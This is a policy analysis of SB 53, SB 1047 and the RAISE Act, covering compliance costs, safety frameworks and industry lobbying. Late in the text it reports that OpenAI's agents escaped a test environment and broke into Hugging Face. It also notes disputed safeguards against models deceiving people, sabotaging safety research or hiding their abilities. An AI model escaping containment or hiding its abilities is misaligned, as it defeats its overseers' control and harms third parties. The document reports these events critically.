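Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic weakened one of its own commitments five months after Newsom signed the bill.

Anthropic's original scaling policy promised to pause development of more dangerous models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. A comprehensive rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that promise and relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already had a similar exception, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released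 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The change fits Anthropic's warning about competition. It also shows that a voluntary promise guarantees little, because the company could withdraw what was probably the industry's best-known safety commitment by publishing a new document.

SB 53 was in force by then and did not prevent this. A large frontier developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good or the new framework to be as strict as the old one. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53, and kept the scaling policy as a voluntary document. A promise that appeared only in the scaling policy may therefore never have been enforceable under SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks.

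SB 53 would apply to a developer that kept a pledge to pause in the framework the law requires but trained past the danger point without telling anyone, because it would have violated that framework. If the developer secretly abandoned the pledge but kept advertising it in another document, the ban on misleading statements would probably apply. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise while pretending to keep it, but lets the company withdraw the promise openly.

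SB 1047's duties would not have depended on what a company had promised. If Anthropic had deleted the same sentence from its policy, it would still have owed reasonable care and still could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The original RAISE Act's ban on deployment would also have applied whatever a company's policy said.

### Who had to change most

Among the largest companies, those with the least developed practices had the most to do. In September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks that had been through several versions, employed staff who tested for dangerous capabilities, and routinely published the results. The *AI Safety Index* found that only these three of the seven companies it assessed reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Meta and xAI had newer frameworks and had published less evidence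 of such testing. Meta also had not accepted the European Code, so it could not simply reuse documents written for the Code.

In that sense SB 53 raised some developers' costs more than others', and the companies whose costs rose least had a commercial reason to like it. But Meta and xAI were also rich incumbents. Writing a framework is a fixed cost, so requiring one could help their competitors mainly by driving Meta or xAI out of the market, and a set of reports was unlikely to do that.

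The incumbents' head start in writing safety frameworks matters less for startups than it first appears. A frontier developer needs no framework until its revenue passes $500 million, so the incumbents' practice gives them no advantage over a newcomer below that threshold. Even above it, the newcomer can promise less than the leaders do. Anthropic had been making specific public commitments for years, and would have to honor the ones it carried into its legal framework or explain publicly why it was dropping them.

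## Compliance costs and the record since SB 53 took effect

Few estimates exist of what these bills would cost a developer. The most specific is in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025), which used chatbots to estimate that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year work would require the equivalent of about half to one and a third full-time employees. Will Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets.

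He published the figures on June 11, 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill. The draft he described required regular outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The version that passed that month did neither, so his range is probably too high for it. The range also doesn't apply directly to the amended act, which removed some requirements and added others, such as transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments.

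### How the estimate works

Rinehart had tried the method three months earlier on three other rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed to comply, then compared their answers with the government's estimates. Two of the rules came under California's consumer privacy act. The third, proposed by the federal Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required developers of very large models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government every quarter.

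| Rule | Official hours, first year | Chatbots' hours, first year | Official hours, later years | Chatbots' hours, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–580 | 18–36 | 40–240 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–730 | 36–108 | 40–150 from ChatGPT; higher than official from all three |
| Federal reports on large models | 333 | 280, 380 and 1,140 | No separate figure | Substantial, on all three answers |
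| RAISE draft | None | 1,070–2,810 | None | 280–1,600 |

Rinehart concluded that officials probably underestimate the burden. That is plausible, but his comparison is weak support for it. The chatbots had no records of what companies had actually spent, and their estimates were not independent, because the three models were trained on much of the same text. The low ends of ChatGPT's first-year ranges for the privacy rules were also below the official figures. Rinehart called all of these estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

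The official figures are unreliable too. Rinehart cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of 200 official estimates of paperwork. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high. Because these errors run in opposite directions, they don't show that officials consistently estimate too low or too high.

For frontier developers, the closest comparison is the federal reporting rule, but its estimated hours per company depend on a guess about how many companies it would cover. The agency estimated 5,000 hours a year in total and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule covered five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, and Claude's answer of 1,140 would be about right rather than about three times too high.

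One of the chatbots' answers on RAISE seems to be public. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a response from Claude that carries a warning that nobody has verified it, has the same maximum for later years as Rinehart's range, 1,600 hours. It breaks the work into eight tasks but adds up their hours incorrectly. The tasks total 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year, but the response gives 2,100 to 2,800. For later years they total 800 to 1,115 hours, but it gives 1,200 to 1,600. If Rinehart used this answer, the top of his later-year range is 43 percent higher than the sum of the tasks. The first-year hours also include 300 to 400 for audits and 200 to 250 for employee protections, although the legislature passed RAISE without either.

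Governments did not produce a better estimate of developers' costs. An August 2025 legislative analysis of SB 53, in CalMatters' collection, estimated only the state's costs. The California Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. By September, legislators had assigned incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. A later analysis, also from CalMatters, put that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year and gave no figure for developers.

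The trade groups that opposed SB 53 complained of significant costs in their joint letter, but the passages the analysis reproduces don't include a figure. Rinehart found one executive who estimated the cost of complying with the federal reporting rule. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, said it could be $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that would be 3,800 to 5,400 hours, well above any of the chatbots' estimates, but the rule was unlikely to apply to her company.

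### A worked example

Suppose that the top of Rinehart's range is right and an hour of compliance work costs $150. The first year then costs

2,810 × $150 = $421,500

Because the compliance cost is fixed, it appears to burden smaller developers more. A developer with $10 million in revenue would spend 4.2 percent of it, while one with $500 million would spend about 0.08 percent.

Estimates of compliance costs depend almost as much on the hourly rate as on the number of hours. California's economists used $56.40 an hour for the risk assessment rule, a blend of wages for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. For the rule on automated decisions, they used a software developer's rate of $91.14. Rinehart objected that many small businesses would have to hire outsiders, and found contract rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for one kind of software engineer. A senior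 lawyer at a large firm can charge $1,000 an hour or more.

| Hourly rate | Cost of 2,810 hours | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56.40 | $158,484 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| $150 | $421,500 | 0.08% | 4.2% |
| $395 | $1,109,950 | 0.22% | 11.1% |
| $1,000 | $2,810,000 | 0.56% | 28.1% |

But the company with $10 million in revenue would not pay any of these sums under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. If it has never begun a training run of more than 10^26 operations, it has no duties as a developer, and its only direct cost is confirming that. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies that develop or deploy frontier models to check whether they have duties under the law. For a startup that only sends requests to someone else's model, this should take a lawyer an hour or two.

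If the company has trained a frontier model, it falls in the lower tier and does not need a safety framework. Claude's breakdown, which was for a different bill and is only a rough guide here, allows 100 to 150 hours for setting up incident reporting and 200 to 250 for employee protections. These are the costliest of SB 53's duties for a small frontier developer. At $150 an hour, they come to $45,000 to $60,000, plus the cost of a short transparency report. That total is about half a percent of the company's revenue and about 0.04 percent of the $139 million that the training run would have cost at the computing price assumed earlier.

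SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have imposed their full costs on this company if its run had cost over $100 million. Even then, the $421,500 in paperwork costs would have been 0.3 percent of the cost of a $139 million run. An expense of that size would be very unlikely to stop investors willing to pay for the run.

The calculation understates one advantage of the incumbents, because Rinehart's hours cover all the work a law requires, including work that some companies were already doing. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote RAISE, argued that it would change little for most AI companies. If an incumbent had already done three quarters of the work, its additional cost in the example would be about $105,000, while a company starting from nothing would pay the full $421,500. Under the final laws, though, a newcomer to the upper tier would by definition have more than $500 million in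 revenue and could afford the difference.

### Delay, lawsuits and overlapping state laws

Compliance hours are probably the smallest part of what a safety law can cost a developer, and a delayed release can easily cost more. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million a month. If a new model would raise its sales by a tenth, holding the model back for a month costs it about $4.2 million in sales, ten times the first-year estimate. A newcomer might lose proportionally more, because it may have only one model to sell and investors waiting to see it.

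SB 53 is unlikely to delay a release for long, since a developer can release a model as soon as it has published its report and done what its own framework requires. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have caused much longer delays, because a company unsure whether a risk was "unreasonable" might have kept testing or waited for its lawyers to agree. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of those longer delays, which would have been the cost most relevant to the claim about startups.

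The estimate also leaves out litigation costs. Legal fees in a dispute over one alleged violation could exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Most of this risk falls on large frontier developers, because the penalty applies only to them. The main exception is the risk of lawsuits by employees.

Developers also face the cost of complying with several states' laws at once. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard and contrasts its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours, but it still needs two filings, two sets of contacts, and lawyers who follow two regulators. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some of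 its own reports, but this helps only if a suitable federal rule exists.

The compliance burden would grow if many states passed frontier safety laws with different definitions, but few have done so. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 AI laws passed by 38 states in a year, but most concern consumer protection and bias, and none matched SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk. The variety of state AI laws may well trouble a startup selling software for hiring or lending, but California's and New York's frontier laws are a small part of it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy research center CSIS, found that by June 2026 the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resemble industry practice had become law. CSIS sees a federal framework as a way to reduce the burden of complying with state laws.

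### Evidence from European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, provides the best evidence that a compliance burden can shift a market toward large companies. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to nearly every organization that handled Europeans' personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue for the worst violations.

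Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring visits. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

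*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, suggests a larger effect on entry. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of those apps were probably small projects whose owners would have found even a few days of legal work too much.

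*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022), compared companies by their exposure to the European market. Profits at exposed companies fell by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while the GDPR hardly affected the largest ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones.

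These studies are evidence that regulation can hurt small companies, and they are good reason to take the fixed-cost argument seriously, but they are harder to apply to SB 53. The GDPR covered small companies from their first European customer, with only minor exemptions, whereas SB 53 exempts almost all of them. The GDPR also restricted the collection of data, which many of the businesses studied depended on, while SB 53 doesn't restrict what data a developer may use or how it trains a model. And in a market with millions of apps, many are barely worth keeping, so a small extra cost removes a lot of them. Very few companies deciding whether to spend $139 million on a training run are so close to breaking even that a small extra cost would change their decision.

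The study of website vendors does suggest that customers could favor large suppliers even if a law exempts small ones based on revenue. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have favored large ones because they trusted them to comply or feared being blamed for a small vendor's mistakes. Business customers could similarly start asking every AI supplier for a safety framework, including those the law exempts. A small laboratory would then have to write one to win contracts. This could happen under SB 53, but nobody seems to have documented it.

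### Frameworks and alleged breaches in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The list includes Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also Magic, a small startup that builds coding models. Magic had far less money than Google, so a startup could evidently afford to write a policy, although a voluntary policy carries less legal risk than one the state can enforce.

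By summer 2026, the five companies usually named as the targets of these laws (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) all had fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that they published and updated them as American and European deadlines approached. The institute thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. SB 53 requires none of the three in any strict form. Because the companies also faced European deadlines, it is impossible to say how much of the new material resulted from California's law.

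The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classed it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The framework called for safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

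OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because an earlier, weaker model already led the field in completing tasks on its own. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive measure of it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and thought the wording was clear.

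The outcome could depend on a few words in OpenAI's own framework. SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it isn't clear that this would excuse a failure to follow the framework. A court might still accept a company's reading of an ambiguous sentence, especially if the company disclosed that reading on the day of release, as OpenAI did in its system card. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by mid-November.

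The disputed accusation concerns one of the richest developers and a commitment more specific than the law required. A lower-tier developer could not have faced it. The dispute also gives developers more reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

The law required even less of OpenAI during a much more serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Presumably this was because most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. Wiener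 told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader bill. The episode suggests that incident reporting will rarely burden developers.

Compliance costs may rise. After the break-in, OpenAI called for amendments requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring every training run would be a continuing engineering expense, which a new laboratory would find much harder to meet than the cost of writing a report. The effect on competition would depend on whether legislators applied the requirement to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

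Even SB 53's existing duties are still being settled. *Trust but Verify*, a November Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes California as now deciding which companies to cover, how much detail frameworks need and how to handle incident reports. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how few people a regulator can turn to for expertise that doesn't also serve the companies, though they aren't evidence of capture.

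### Investors and new laboratories

If investors had expected SB 1047 to protect incumbents, the shares of large AI companies might have risen when the bill advanced and fallen after the veto. No study of this seems to exist, and one would be difficult to do because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent, was publicly traded but worth about $2 trillion, so a gain or loss of $100 million from the bill would have been 0.005 percent of its value. Its share price often moves by 1 percent in a day for no clear reason.

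Studies of how markets responded to other AI rules have had mixed results. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much companies and analysts talked about AI on earnings calls, then tracked share prices over the ten trading days after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Shares of the companies that talked about AI most did 1.84 percent worse than shares of those that talked about it least. The gap shrank when Shen left out large firms, so investors seem to have expected the order to hurt large firms more, the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. But most companies that discuss AI on earnings calls don't build frontier models, and other news also moved prices during those ten days.

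*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, published by the International Monetary Fund, examined the EU's April 2021 proposal of its AI Act and found that companies with both a deeper presence in Europe and faster growth in AI hiring earned higher returns at the announcement. Investors may have thought established companies would cope better with the rules than others, which would give some support to the fixed-cost argument. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan found that shareholders favored state and local laws against the misuse of AI, and that the laws reduced companies' risk (summarized in Gies College of Business, 2025). But shareholders can favor a law because it reassures customers, even if it doesn't hurt any competitor.

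Predictions about relocation are also weak evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 1047. In August 2024, its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* publicized an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave if the bill passed. In support, the Chamber cited the size of one AI-related sector, which had 111,259 employees in 3,496 establishments and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These figures show what California would lose if the whole sector left, but not how much of it would leave over a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Nobody could test the forecast because the bill was vetoed.

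Wharton suggests that companies regulated under SB 53 might leave California if they find the rules too burdensome. But moving would gain them little, because the law also applies to companies based outside the state. No frontier developer has clearly left California because of SB 53.

New laboratories have also continued to raise money. Reflection AI, a New York startup, announced a $2 billion round in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. Newsom had signed SB 53 less than two weeks earlier, and RAISE was awaiting Hochul's signature. Reflection's investors had presumably agreed to most of the terms before SB 53 became law, but both bills had been public for months. The round shows that the bills didn't deter investment in one company of the sort critics said they would hurt most, though they may have deterred others.

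Better data may not settle the question soon. The GDPR studies worked because economists could compare companies exposed to European law with similar ones that weren't. SB 53 covers practically every American frontier developer, and most of them also face the EU's rules, so there is no obvious comparison group. If fewer startups train frontier models in 2027, the cause could be SB 53, RAISE, European law, the price of chips or the lead that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have.

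## Which companies supported and opposed each bill

Most large AI developers opposed or criticized SB 1047. Of the large developers, only Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and none seems to have endorsed the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it.

Some of these positions were firmer than others. In Sacramento, a company can register as "oppose unless amended" or "support if amended", meaning that amendments could change its position. It can also send a letter without registering, or stay silent and let a trade association lobby, though some of the association's members may disagree with its position. Executives sometimes give opinions that their companies never adopt.

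### SB 1047

| Date in 2024 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and other associations | Opposed |
| June | More than a dozen small AI companies and research groups | Supported |
| Early July | Google | Oppose unless amended |
| Early July | Meta | "Concerns", without formal opposition |
| Early July | IBM | Opposed |
| Summer | Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Opposed |
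| July 23 | Anthropic | Support if amended |
| August 2 | Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Opposed |
| August 21 | Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs; no request to sign |
| August 26 | Elon Musk, head of xAI | In favor, speaking for himself |
| None | Microsoft | No known position of its own |

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis for the positions of Google, Meta and IBM. Transformer found no large technology company that publicly supported the bill. Microsoft and the other major AI companies either lobbied against it or belonged to associations that did, though Transformer cautions that members don't necessarily share an association's view.

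Google and Meta both sent letters criticizing the bill. According to The Markup (2024), Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters report in ThePrint attributes to Meta a warning very similar to Google's, so one of the two outlets may have confused the letters. A Meta representative called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, so Meta was probably closer to outright opposition than the word "concerns" suggests.

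In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, mainly because biological, chemical and nuclear threats are matters of national security. It also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing safety protocols. It didn't ask for lower penalties, a higher threshold or an exemption for startups, so it is hard to tell which duties it expected to be expensive.

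In July, Anthropic wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks offering conditional support for the bill. After legislators adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added "we are not certain of this". News reports often treated the second letter as an endorsement, although Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in it.

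In the letter, Anthropic expected the burden to be feasible "for companies like ours", which a critic alleging regulatory capture could read as an admission that other companies would struggle. But it also expected the bill to affect large laboratories while "largely exempting smaller players", and it approved of letting each company decide the details of its own safety protocol.

Anthropic still wanted less regulation than the bill contained. It objected to the state's influence over auditors, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections it thought people could abuse. If Anthropic had hoped strict audits would burden its rivals more than itself, it would have had little reason to complain about them. Self-interest can explain its objection to making cloud companies check on their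 customers, since Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing, would have had to make those checks.

Musk posted on August 26 that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. He had called for AI regulation for years. In 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Competitive advantage is an unlikely explanation for his support, even though he was suing OpenAI and had founded a competitor, xAI. Because xAI had no published safety framework in 2024, the bill would probably have required more new work from xAI than from OpenAI.

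### Associations and investors against SB 1047

The business associations were more hostile to the bill than most of the companies were. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. The Chamber also said that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, so its membership must have included large developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and duplicated federal work.

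The number of associations on the committee's June list of opponents is weak evidence of what AI companies thought. The list includes groups whose members presumably did not plan to train frontier models, such as the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association.

The Chamber of Progress, whose corporate backers include Google, made one of the most explicit arguments that SB 1047 would protect incumbents. It told the committee that the bill gave the largest companies' models, and models built on them, "special treatment" that would "entrench the largest incumbent players". On its website, the group described these derivative models as the kind large companies favor.

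OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their main models from scratch, so they would have had the heavier duties, while the lighter treatment of derivatives mostly helped startups that build on someone else's model. The Chamber's argument was therefore wrong about the usual case, but it had some basis in one defect in the early draft. A developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed that the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee noticed this loophole and closed it with amendments in June.

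Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, set up a website called stopsb1047.com and argued that the bill would handicap startups. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance while startups must pay for outside counsel. This is the ordinary fixed-cost argument, and it is sound for any startup the bill covered. The firm's evidence that the bill would cover many startups was much weaker:

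- **Money raised.** The firm claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and noted that several of its own companies had raised well over that amount. But the bill's threshold applied to the cost of one training run, not to money raised. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $139 million, as estimated earlier, a startup that had raised $150 million would have had to spend 93 percent of it on a single run.
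- **Existing models.** The firm counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations and suggested that coverage would spread quickly. That figure was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models were new ones that their developers had trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill covered none of them.
- **Cheaper computing.** The firm thought Moore's Law, the observation that chips steadily improve at little extra cost, made it virtually certain that the bill would soon cover many startups. For new models, cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect because of the $100 million cost condition. The firm was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, which had no cost condition in the draft it was criticizing.

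The letter argues that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers. It cites an article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year, although OpenAI was not the kind of company the firm claimed to be protecting.

Y Combinator organized a letter from startups claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", and he was right that an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been a crime. The draft required a certification under penalty of perjury, but perjury has to be willful, as Andreessen Horowitz itself acknowledged.

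Some small companies disagreed with the investors. The committee's list of supporters includes Elicit, which makes a research assistant, as well as Gladstone AI, Normative and two small venture funds. Nearly all the startups on either side were far below the thresholds, so their positions reflected what they thought of the bill, or feared it might become, more than costs they would have faced.

### SB 53

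| Date in 2025 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | OpenAI | Asked Newsom to accept European or federal commitments in place of state rules, without naming SB 53 |
| September 8 | Anthropic | Endorsed |
| September 11 | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association and others | Opposed |
| September 11 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association | Oppose unless amended |
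| September 11 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Not registered on either side |
| After passage | OpenAI | Could "live with it" |
| After signing | Meta | Called it a positive step |

The September 11 entries come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

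Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last major amendments. In its letter of support, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", a harsher judgment of SB 1047 than it had given Newsom. It also wrote that the bill would create "a level playing field", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with practices similar to its own. It did not mention Meta or xAI, which had newer frameworks and more work to do. The letter is consistent with both a sincere wish to stop competitors from cutting corners and a wish to make less careful competitors spend more.

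In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so this would have spared it most of the additional work. A new American laboratory could also have qualified, but only by signing the European code or finding a federal agency willing to make an agreement with it.

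After the bill passed, OpenAI said only that it could live with the law, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to have supported it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Meta welcomed the law as a step toward balanced regulation after Newsom signed it. Companies have good reason to be polite about a law they must obey, so these statements are poor evidence of what OpenAI and Meta wanted while the legislature was deciding.

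Google and Microsoft took no known public position of their own on SB 53. Either might have been content with the bill or preferred to let the associations object to it.

The bill's opponents made the clearest request to put duties on smaller developers. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, objected to basing the rules on a developer's size. They argued that small companies could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also quoted a warning against size-based thresholds from the expert group that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

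Removing the revenue threshold, with no other change, would have given a new laboratory with a frontier model the same duties as Google. Incumbents trying to burden newcomers would likely want such a change, but the associations may not have expected legislators to adopt it. They could have raised the point mainly to make the bill look badly designed. In the same letter, they asked for lighter penalties and time to correct violations, which would have helped every covered developer. The expert group also agreed with them about the risk from small developers, so their argument was reasonable on safety grounds.

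### The RAISE Act

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic | No official position; co-founder Jack Clark worried about smaller companies |
| Second half of 2025 | AI Alliance | Opposed |
| Second half of 2025 | Tech:NYC | Lobbied against it |
| By October 2025 | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress | Asked Hochul to veto it |
| By October 2025 | American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz | Advertised and lobbied against it |
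| Late 2025 | Leading the Future | Lobbied against it and campaigned against its author, Alex Bores |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Welcomed the signed law and called for federal legislation |
| None | Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | No known public position of their own |

Anthropic did not support the RAISE Act early on. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark posted that the company had no official position and that the bill's breadth could be a risk for smaller companies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was behind the states' AI laws and meant them to hurt startups. OpenAI took no known position on the bill before Hochul signed it. By then, she and the legislators had agreed to replace most of the text, so both companies' praise in December is evidence only of support for the weaker version.

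The AI Alliance argued that the act would narrow the market "to just a few proprietary models". That would benefit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the group did not accuse any of them of asking for the bill. Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance in 2023, so its opposition partly reflected the interests of two very large companies, one of which the act would have covered. Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, also had large members, including Google. Individual members of either group may not have shared its position.

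Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill. By his account, some gave detailed comments, while others gave none and later spent money to kill it. He singled out venture capital groups in California. As the bill's author, he had reason to portray its opponents as unserious, but the advertising records do show a campaign backed by investors.

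Opposition to RAISE was well funded but not broad. According to San Francisco Public Press, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported the bill, and its supporters included startups and some venture capital firms.

### Lobbying and campaign money

| Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200,000 | Lobbying in California on SB 53 |
| American Innovators Network | More than $250,000 | Contracts with lobbying firms in New York during 2025 |
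| American Innovators Network | More than $100,000 | Online advertising against RAISE and other New York bills |
| Guests at a fundraiser co-hosted by Bores | Nearly $250,000 | Hochul's re-election campaign |
| Meta | $65 million | Two super PACs, mostly to help candidates who favor the technology industry |
| Donors to Leading the Future | More than $100 million | Elections across the country and opposition to AI regulation |
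| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation |

San Francisco Public Press, citing state lobbying records, says Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, which the company ended up endorsing. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but don't divide its spending among them, so some of the money may have gone toward other bills. The reports also don't record what the company asked for, so Anthropic could have been lobbying to pass SB 53, to weaken it, or both.

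OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, as Ghaffary (2024) reported, but she gives no amounts.

The American Innovators Network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against RAISE and between $57,000 and about $70,000 on Facebook ads. The Google ads received more than six million views. Some of the Facebook ads warned that the bill was bad for startups and supplied a form letter to send to Hochul. One of the group's lobbying contracts described plans to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions and social media.

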